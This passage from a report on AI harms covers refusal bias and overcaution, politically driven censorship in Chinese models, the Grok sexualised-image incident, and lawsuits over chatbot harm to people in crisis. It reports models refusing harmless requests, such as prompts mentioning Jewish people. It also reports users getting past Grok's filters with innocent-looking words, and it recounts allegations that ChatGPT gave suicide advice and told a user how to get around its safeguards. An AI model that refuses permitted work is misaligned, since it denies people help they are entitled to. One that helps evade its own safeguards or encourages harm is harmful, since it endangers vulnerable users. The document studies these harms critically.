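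On one set of prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones. A small DeepSeek model refused almost no harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 30% of harmful ones. Both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones. Developers therefore can't assume that a model with a high refusal rate is safe. The harmless prompts in this set were deliberately written to sound dangerous, so the 11% figure is not the refusal rate an ordinary user would see.

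Models mistakenly refused harmless prompts about some groups more often than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. When a user said they were proud to be Jewish, the older Llama-3-8B declined to respond because the answer might seem discriminatory. The word "Jewish" appears so often in hateful text that a safeguard can come to treat it as a warning sign. Other groups received too little protection. For example, Airavata produced harmful content for 9% of prompts about people with mental disabilities.

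*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that refusals depend on the group a request names. Refusal rates were highest for Jews and Muslims among religious groups, and consistently low for Americans, Canadians and the French among nationalities. A high refusal rate protects a group from insulting content, but it can also block harmless content about that group. Auditors need to report refusal rates for insulting and harmless requests separately for each group.

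More recent models can be overcautious about politics too. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did so 95% to 97% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 70% of the time. Haiku scored lower partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics to some posts, which is irritating but isn't censorship.

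### Political censorship

Some restrictions on political speech are deliberate. Chinese regulations require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. To look for the effects of these rules, Quelle and colleagues repeated their test with 50 factual statements critical of China, such as the statement that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The figures below show how often selected models wrote a post that kept the statement intact.

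| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

The drop for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that some caution about grave accusations is normal, but the drops for DeepSeek and Kimi were three to four times as large. GLM, which is also Chinese, hardly changed, so a developer's nationality alone doesn't determine the result.

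In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the cities and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. General caution can't explain this difference, because the requests were otherwise identical.

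The models also refused more often when a request involved organising people than when it expressed an opinion, even if the purpose was to support the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that the state tolerates some criticism but suppresses collective action. The models went further and also refused some criticism that involved no organising, although they could tell the two apart when asked to classify them. In a broader comparison, the refusal rates of Chinese and American models differed by an estimated 18 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers left out two American models.

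Counting only refusals understates censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "hard" censorship, an outright refusal, from "soft" censorship, an evasive answer that users may not realise is incomplete. In Chinese, the models that Liu and colleagues tested shifted from refusals towards evasive answers.

The reach of censorship also depends on whether it comes from the provider's service or the model's training. Kimi's provider blocked 55 of 200 China-critical prompts with a filter before the model could answer. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 China-sensitive questions differed from those of mostly Western models, but that answers from a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Both results point to the provider's service. But Liu and colleagues found the gap between requests about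 China and requests about other places even among downloadable models, which suggests that training contributes too. A provider's filter affects only that service's customers, while restrictions learned in training remain wherever people install the model, so a student in Nairobi may encounter Chinese political limits in an app that doesn't mention China.

Under Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company facing conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour human rights as far as it can. A Chinese developer can't ignore Chinese law, but it could apply its restrictions only to its service in China and not to the model it releases worldwide.

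### Language models as moderators

Social media companies can also use language models to decide which posts to remove. The calculation for the illustrative filter applies here too, and a mistake removes something a person has already published. These mistakes are easier to find than a chatbot's mistaken refusals because the author can see that the post is gone and can appeal.

The closest evidence in these studies comes from the AI "judges" that researchers use to label answers as safe or harmful. In the test by Vij and colleagues, the judge's labels differed from human reviewers' labels in 19% of Japanese cases, 15% of Telugu cases and 11% of Mandarin cases. It often labeled answers as safe when they began with a warning and then gave harmful details. In Cantonese, reviewers found that it failed to account for regional context and labeled encouragement of wrongdoing as safe if there were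 no detailed instructions.

Dahir's judge model declined to classify 34 of 800 answers because its safeguards stopped it, and 22 of the 34 were in Somali. A platform that used such a model as a moderator would need people who read Somali to review the posts it declined to classify. These judges assessed chatbot answers, and posts full of slang, irony and reclaimed insults may well be harder to classify. Before a platform lets a model remove posts, it should compare the model's decisions with those of native speakers in each language, separately for hateful posts and for harmless posts by members of the groups that hate speech targets.

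### Do laboratory scores predict harm?

Some test scores measure harm more directly than others. If a model refuses to help someone write about being Jewish, the refusal is the harm, provided that the test prompt resembles what people actually ask. If a model gives a Dalit candidate a low rating, harm follows only when a service or a family acts on it. If it writes a threatening message, someone still has to send it. Tests for this kind of misuse measure the opportunity for harm, not the number of victims. Quelle and colleagues make the same distinction, since their benchmark measures whether models will assist a state campaign but not whether the posts change anyone's beliefs.

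The tested system may also differ from the product. Many researchers test a model without the filters that a commercial chatbot adds, which could stop some of the failures. But most of these tests use one request and one answer, so they can miss problems that build up over weeks of conversation with a person in crisis. Scores also go out of date. Claude Opus 5 produced posts supporting state propaganda claims in 13% of tests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, so a customer relying on the older result would have overestimated the newer model's resistance.

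A bad test score is more informative than a good one. If a model fails on a plainly worded request in the laboratory, its developer should expect the same failure in use unless another safeguard catches it. Passing a few hundred test prompts does not show how the model will handle the millions that nobody tested.

Researchers could test how well laboratory scores predict harm. They would choose several products with different scores, and trained reviewers would count the harmful answers and mistaken refusals in a random sample of real conversations from each. If the products ranked in roughly the same order on both measures, the laboratory test would be a useful stand-in for behaviour in use. To link the scores to harm, the researchers would then have to compare that ranking with reports from the people affected, including those who have never used the products.

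## Incident records of sexual images made without consent

A fake sexual image of a real person damages several rights. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), held that such an image is the victim's personal information even though what it shows never happened, because it appears to be about an identifiable person. The Commissioner also listed blackmail, bullying, grooming and job loss among the possible consequences.

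These images also threaten equality, because most victims are female. Amnesty International says that AI-made child sexual abuse images overwhelmingly show girls, citing a July 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked the names of 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these members, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. These counts include weak links, such as a search result that leads nowhere. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. The researchers also often found pages that showed a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a "nudify" app, which alters a photograph to make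 the person in it appear naked.

A usage policy does little for the people shown in these images, because it applies to the user who writes the prompt, and the people shown may never learn that the images exist. xAI already banned pornographic depictions of real people when its chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of them in large numbers around January 2026.

### What Grok allowed

xAI belongs to the same corporate group as the social network X. People can use Grok through its own app and website, through a chat window inside X, or by mentioning the account @Grok in a public conversation on X. In the first two cases the result stays private unless the user shares it. The @Grok account posts its pictures where anyone reading the conversation can see them.

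The Canadian findings describe how Grok's image features developed. Grok gained image generation in August 2024, and by about April 2025 users could ask the @Grok account to edit photographs. A new model in July 2025 preserved faces more accurately, which made edits more useful but also made fakes more convincing. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures across X, including those other users had posted. Users soon found innocent-looking words that got sexual requests past the filters.

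On 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* analysis, that the @Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days after his post, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

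### How many images were sexual

The table shows the counts from three groups that examined the images independently: the newspaper, CCDH (the campaign group that tested OpenAI's reporting form) and AI Forensics (a nonprofit whose results the Canadian Commissioner cites).

| | *New York Times* | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the estimate | 31 December–8 January | 29 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
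| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 | More than 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children | People in minimal clothing |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | Over half |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million | No estimate |

The newspaper used one AI model to find pictures of women and a second to decide whether they were sexual, and its journalists checked a selection by hand. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and applied that proportion to the 4.6 million images that *The Decoder* gives as Grok's total for the period. The two estimates differ mainly because CCDH also counted men and children, covered two more days and used a broad definition that included people in swimwear or underwear. Many of its estimated 3 million sexualised images therefore showed no nudity. Neither count establishes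 how many of the people shown had consented.

CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging a stranger's age from a picture adds more uncertainty. Even the bottom of that range would be a very serious failure. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That goes beyond the evidence, because 23,000 is a central estimate and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

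For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those videos were probably more explicit than most of Grok's pictures, but people had to look for them. Grok posted its images in conversations that the victims and their acquaintances might already be reading.

### The restrictions and what tests found afterwards

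X and xAI tightened Grok's limits in stages. Outsiders kept finding ways to make the images, though this became much harder in some parts of the product.

| Restriction | What outsiders then found |
|---|---|
| 8 January: X lets only paying users make images through @Grok | The number of images fell sharply |
| 14 January: X announces a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing | On 16 January, *The Guardian* reported making videos of real, clothed women stripping to bikinis and posting them on X |
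| 20 January: date by which, the companies say, strict safeguards applied worldwide | On 9 March, the Dutch foundation Offlimits turned a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing |

AI Forensics provides the best evidence that the restrictions had an effect. People in minimal clothing appeared in over half of its sample from late December but in close to 10% of its sample from 13 and 14 January. The total number of images also fell, so the number of sexualised images must have fallen by even more than their share did. A public fake of a real person is itself an injury, so this drop is closer to outcome evidence than anything in the company reports or laboratory tests. Nobody had a comparison group, however, so fading interest may explain part of the drop.

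Researchers also measured the drop only in what they could see. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the @Grok account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that users could still make sexual content privately in the app and on the website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions reports that the app was still undressing real people. Yet the companies told the Canadian Commissioner that they had extended the @Grok safeguards to the app and website on 14 January. When the Commissioner asked how many harmful images the app and website had produced, xAI said it had no reliable way to tell.

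X told the Commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not give the starting number, so we can't tell how many violations continued or how many people they harmed.

The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) considered the Offlimits test. On 6 March the companies' lawyers had "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed intimate images of real people without their consent. Offlimits made its video three days later. The companies then repeated the foundation's prompts and reported that Grok refused them, but this did not reassure the judge. That caution is technically justified because an image generator can respond differently to the same request, so one refusal does not prove that a safeguard is reliable.

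The companies said they had not tested prompts that gave an age under 18 because doing so is prohibited. This is a real difficulty, since a tester who succeeds may have created illegal material. But without running these tests, the companies should not have claimed that their products cannot produce sexual images of children.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in October that Grok had still produced sexualised images when users stated that the subjects had not consented. The article does not say when those tests took place, so they are weak evidence of how Grok behaved that month.

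### What regulators have found

X and xAI argued in both Canada and the Netherlands that the user makes the image and Grok is only a tool. The argument has some merit, since a user who undresses a classmate has chosen to do so. The Canadian Commissioner rejected this defence because the companies built the tool, host it and offer it as a business. They had no process for checking consent. The Commissioner accepted that checking it might be impractical on a general social network, but held that companies can't escape a duty because of a difficulty they created, and that if they cannot verify consent, they must stop the tool from making the images. The Amsterdam judge did not decide whether the companies were liable alongside users, but ruled that xAI was in any case the right party to prevent the images because it controls what Grok can do.

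The Canadian findings also show how an impact assessment can miss a product's worst harm. X had assessed the privacy effects of an earlier image model and did not update that assessment for the new one until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, reasoning that the account only gave people another way to reach existing features. It overlooked that the account publishes its results. xAI had foreseen that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation, but rated the risk as low. One of its precautions limited how many requests people could make without logging in, which might slow down a few criminals but does nothing to stop large numbers of logged-in users from undressing strangers in images as a joke.

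X's risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act had a similar gap. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the product had tens of millions of users.

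Regulators have had less success in changing the product. The Commissioner found that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law and recommended that they suspend the image tool until they could show that its safeguards worked. They refused, and the Commissioner "can't force them to do it", according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. The companies agreed to annual independent audits and regular monitoring for fakes that get past the safeguards. They also described new filters and limits on free accounts. In June 2026 the Commissioner still considered the case unresolved, because nobody had shown that these measures worked.

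The Dutch court had stronger powers. Its interim order prohibited xAI from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. Each company that fails to comply must pay €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) interprets the order as a worldwide ban in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives, but the order itself is narrower.

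Two larger investigations remain open. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026 and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator temporarily dropped some questions about children's access to pornography in October to concentrate on X's duties over illegal content. It has not yet issued provisional findings. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December.

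### Why reports of child abuse material are hard to compare

The random samples of Grok's output are unusually good evidence because, unlike most other figures on AI and child sexual abuse, they do not depend on anyone reporting a picture. Companies report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house, and reports can rise because abuse has grown, because more companies have started looking for it, or because they have installed better detectors.

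Suppose a service hosts 1,000 illegal images each year and its software finds 100 of them. If a new detector finds 600 the next year, reports rise sixfold although the amount of abuse is the same. If instead the number of images doubles to 2,000 but the company cuts its safety staff and finds only 50, reports fall by half.

Reports from AI companies also cover more than newly generated images. About 84% of Anthropic's reports in the first half of 2026 came from hash-matching, which can't recognise a newly generated picture, so most of its reports probably concern existing material that users uploaded. Counting these reports as "AI-related" abuse would exaggerate how much new material the models create. The reports still matter because the existing photographs show real children and the uploads can lead the police to an offender.

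Counts of removed posts can greatly understate how many sexualised images were made. By 6 March 2026, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. Grok had produced millions of sexualised images worldwide. No one knows how many showed Canadians, but users probably reported only a small fraction of them. Random checks of Grok's outputs, with legal protection for reviewers who handle illegal material, would give a better estimate.

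### Safeguards inside the product

In 2024, several large AI developers signed the Safety by Design commitments, an effort led by the child protection nonprofit Thorn. They agreed to remove child abuse material from training data, test whether their models can produce it, and maintain protections after release. Signing the commitments or publishing a progress report does not show that a model produces less abuse material unless the company also publishes test results.

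Even after developers remove abusive images from the training data, a model may still be able to produce new ones by combining what it learned from images of naked adults and ordinary images of children. Developers can reduce this risk by also removing adult sexual material, though this makes the model worse at painting nudes. Removing training images helps less against the kind of edit that Grok made, because the user supplied the victim's face and the model needed only a general knowledge of bodies and clothes.

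Blocking sexual edits of real people is the measure with the best evidence, because of the fall in Grok's public output. The companies could have added this block before launch. The Commissioner concluded that they could have built a safer editor at a similar cost and with similar benefits to users. The leotards and the undressing videos show why filters that look for particular garments or words are weak. A stronger design would compare the original photograph with the result and reject any edit that leaves an identifiable person wearing much less. This would also stop a swimwear shop from editing its own catalogue, or someone from changing their own holiday picture, but those users have other tools and their loss is small compared with the harm to victims.

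Restricting the tool to paying customers reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, which may deter some from misusing it. On its own, however, the restriction doesn't stop subscribers from making sexual images of people without their consent.

Hash-matching helps once a picture is circulating, because a service can block further uploads without the victim having to report each copy. xAI told the Commissioner that it used NCMEC's database and other lists of known abuse images. Those lists could not have stopped Grok's output in January, because each edit produced a new image.

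### Bans on nudify apps and takedown deadlines

A nudify app has no other purpose, so the remedy is to remove it, whereas a general chatbot can block sexual edits and keep its other features. An EU ban on nudify tools took effect in early December 2026, too recently for any evidence of results. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the "gateway" pages that send visitors to the apps. They found such pages for 22 members of the European Parliament. They would also place duties on app stores, payment providers, web hosts and search engines. This is sensible because an anonymous developer abroad can ignore a regulator but still needs a way to reach customers and take their money. Search engines can still list a site's pages after it has been shut down. For 26 members, they listed pages on domains that were no longer in operation, including some that the authorities had seized.

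Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition when it had yet to enforce the Digital Services Act against X. But the two rules serve different purposes. The Act's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm they studied occurs on small and often offshore sites.

Takedown rules apply after someone has made the image. Platforms in the United States and Britain must now remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to adopt measures to stop such images from spreading. A deadline lets victims demand removal by a set time, and quick removal can limit how many people save a copy. But victims usually have to find the image first. Engadget calculates from CCDH's estimate that Grok made an average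 of 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, it would have made about 550,000 more in 48 hours.

### Models that people have already downloaded

None of the restrictions on Grok would work on an image model that someone runs on their own computer, because the developer cannot control it there and the user can delete any safety software that came with it. People can also train an open model further on sexual pictures or on photographs of a particular person, and share the altered model. Removing the original model from a website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

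Developers of open models can act mainly before release. They can clean the training data, test whether a little further training restores the model's ability to make sexual images of real people or children, and decide not to publish the model if it does. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban to also cover the misuse of open models. That could give authorities a basis for acting against websites that distribute altered versions or sell their output, but it would not disable copies on private hard drives.

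The remaining option is to act on the images once they appear, by matching them, taking them down and prosecuting the people who make them. These measures depend on someone noticing the images. If a student makes a fake of a classmate with a downloaded model and shares it in an encrypted group chat, no AI company has a record of the request, no public platform hosts the picture, and the classmate may find out only when someone in the group tells her.

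## Court records and field tests of chatbots used by children and people in crisis

Harm from a chatbot can be harder to detect than fake sexual images, which other people can find and count. The harm can build up over weeks in a conversation that only one person reads, and outsiders may learn of it only when a family or a court makes the chat history public.

A chatbot that encourages a suicidal person, or helps someone plan an attack, endangers the right to life. Death is the most severe harm because it is irreversible. Bad answers to a person with psychosis or an eating disorder can undermine the right to health. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children rights to special protection and privacy. Adults need privacy too, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else.

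### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

A language model writes each answer by processing the conversation so far. In a short exchange, a sentence such as "I don't want to be alive" makes up most of the text the model processes. After several hundred messages it is a tiny part, and the rest may have set an intimate, agreeable tone that the model tends to continue. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also found that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let it through.

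Even a safeguard that never weakens will probably fail if a user sends enough dangerous messages. If it handles each one correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1% after one message but 63% after a hundred. Real errors probably aren't independent, because a bad answer becomes part of the text the model uses to write the next one.

A conversation can be dangerous even when no single message looks alarming. A question about the dose of a common medicine seems ordinary unless the same person wrote an hour earlier, perhaps in a different chat, that they wanted to die. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, blames ChatGPT for persuading the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Habib told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well,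 came up 32 times in three sessions. This is his allegation, not a court's finding. A filter that looks for alarming words would miss this kind of harm.

### The Raine case

On 26 August 2025, the day OpenAI published that admission about long conversations, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people he loved, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that it advised him on suicide methods and offered to help draft a note, according to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

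OpenAI replied in November that the full chats show that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The company also wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted selected portions of the chats that need more context. OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, a response that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called "disturbing", according to PC Gamer.

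The history of suicidal thoughts is OpenAI's strongest argument, because a court will have to decide how much the chats contributed to a death that may have had several causes. The hundred referrals help the company less, because they show that one safeguard worked but not what ChatGPT wrote in its other answers. They also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of danger that his parents knew nothing about. The argument from the terms of use is the weakest in human rights terms, because the safeguard exists to protect people who are thinking about suicide.

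No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. California's courts have combined his parents' suit with others over the GPT-4o model into one San Francisco proceeding, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' case, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October, including the Habib family's.

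In an earlier case against Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, the judge let most of a family's claims proceed. The judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers a chatbot's output. The ruling did not establish that the app had caused a death.

### Tumbler Ridge and other violence

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, but she opened another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

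The company admits those facts, but plaintiffs allege much more. Families filed the first seven lawsuits in San Francisco in April (Michigan Public, 2026). They claim that OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and was negligent not to report it. They also claim that ChatGPT was a defective product because it neither challenged the user nor directed her to help. Teachers, students and a principal sued in September, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The government of British Columbia also sued, asserting that one call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

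In a filing of 7 December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits and argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police and that the plaintiffs had quoted the chats selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

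If the second figure is right, it contradicts the claim that the chatbot never directed her to help. The first figure is less reassuring, because even if ChatGPT had refused 99% of her dangerous requests, 1,800 refusals would mean it also gave about 18 harmful answers. According to CP24, the magazine *Mother Jones*, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made and told her how to get around its safeguards.

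Outsiders may soon be able to check both accounts. On 3 December, Judge Corley of the federal court in San Francisco ordered the release of the chat logs, with narrow redactions and without the conversations about weapons and explosives. She has not decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

Other suits concern harm to people who were not using the chatbot. After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that Microsoft had approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT although it knew the safety testing had been cut short. Fortune (2025) described it as the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. A federal judge refused to pause a related case to wait for the state courts. He noted that liability for failing to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and that its knowledge may differ between the risks of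 self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal). OpenAI is also fighting a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026, eight American states filed coordinated suits against the company, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

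Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common such harm is, because families sue after the worst outcomes and only if they find the chats. The main source of information on how often it happens is the company itself.

### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week would have had such conversations, so even a small flaw in ChatGPT's responses could affect many people at risk. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since many people would have had these thoughts without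 it.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap somewhat. It warns that all these estimates may change significantly as its methods improve, because the conversations are rare and hard to detect.

The same publication reports three measurements of an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's main model. The first column of figures below gives OpenAI's estimate from real conversations, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The second gives clinicians' comparison of the new model's answers in difficult conversations with those of the older GPT-4o. The third gives the share of answers rated acceptable in an automated test before and after the update.

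| Subject | Fewer poor answers in real use | Fewer poor answers, judged by clinicians | Acceptable answers in the automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

All three methods showed an improvement, so a real one is likely, but its size is much less certain. OpenAI had already reported that the August model gave over 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A further cut of 65% would bring the total reduction from GPT-4o to about 74%. The clinicians also compared with GPT-4o, but found a cut of only 39% for psychosis and mania. They judged harder conversations, which may explain the gap, or they may have been stricter than the company's software. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

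OpenAI gave no starting rate for its real-use percentages, just as X gave none when it claimed to have halved Grok's violations, so outsiders can't tell how many people still get a poor answer. OpenAI did report absolute figures for its automated test, in which the new model still failed about 9% of the suicide and self-harm conversations. It chose those conversations to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

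OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a difficult test of long conversations. In May 2026 it introduced "safety summaries", short temporary notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in a later chat. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the accompanying updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A score above 95% cannot rise by 50%, so the May test must have been different, and probably harder, which means the two results can't be combined into a trend.

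The summaries are a sensible way to catch warning signs scattered across several chats. But they also mean that OpenAI keeps notes on some users' worst moments, and the notes are not always accurate. In OpenAI's own evaluation, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a novelist's murder plot were recorded as a real intention, the novelist might find ChatGPT unhelpful in later chats without knowing why.

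### What independent tests found

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, wrote 30 questions about suicide, had clinicians grade them by risk, and put each one to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 100 times (reported in Fortune, 2025). The chatbots reliably declined to answer the most dangerous questions directly. They were much less consistent on questions of intermediate risk, and ChatGPT and Claude answered some that the clinicians considered warning signs. Gemini often declined to give even basic statistics, which is over-blocking when a student or worried parent asks.

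The same month, CCDH researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then repeated their prompts to collect 1,200 responses and rated more than half of them harmful. Like the RAND questions, these prompts were chosen to be risky, so neither result measures the error rate in ordinary use.

Both tests predate OpenAI's October 2025 update, so they cannot confirm or refute its figures. RAND also asked each question on its own, the setting in which OpenAI says its safeguards work best. To check the newer models independently, trained people would need to play a user in distress over hundreds of messages and several days, and clinicians would need to rate the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

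### Referrals, parental controls and age estimation

The oldest measure is referral to a crisis line. ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. In September 2025, OpenAI also began sending some conversations that show acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it says follow safety rules more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). A referral takes little effort to provide and leaves the choice to call with the user. Its effect depends on whether the person calls, which referral counts don't measure.

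OpenAI introduced parental controls the same month. A parent who links their account to their teenager's can adjust its settings but cannot read the conversations. If OpenAI's software and its human reviewers detect possible acute distress, the company may alert the parent, sharing only the information needed to keep the child safe. This is a reasonable compromise between protection and a child's privacy, although an alert could endanger a teenager whose distress comes from an abusive parent. The controls do not help families who never link their accounts or a teenager who opens a second one. OpenAI has reported "encouraging engagement from families", but that describes use of the feature, not its effect. To learn the effect, researchers would have to ask families who received an alert whether they already knew about the distress and what happened next.

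Age estimation is meant to reach teenagers whose parents haven't set up parental controls. OpenAI began introducing it in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software uses an account's details and patterns of use to estimate whether its owner is under 18, and applies stricter limits if so. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18 and the software is right 90% of the time for both teenagers and adults. It would restrict 90 teenagers, miss 10, and wrongly restrict 90 adults, so half the people restricted would be adults. Those adults can prove their age, but they may have to submit a selfie or an identity document.

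Knowing a user's age helps only if the product acts on it. Judge Corley wrote that the Tumbler Ridge logs concern a user who "identified herself as a minor" and who allegedly still received violent sexual fantasies on request. Because she had already said she was a minor, a better age estimate would have added nothing.

The attachment that makes companion features attractive can also draw people away from family and friends. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI still allows such conversations but trains ChatGPT to encourage relationships with real people. Character.AI's approach is easier to verify, but it removes something that lonely teenagers may value, and they can get around it by giving a false age or switching to another app.

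### The duty to warn and the privacy of users

Therapists in California can have a duty to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI argues that it does not have the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist". It says it has no professional relationship with its users, will never know anything about most of them, and often cannot tell whether a user is describing a real plan or a fictional one.

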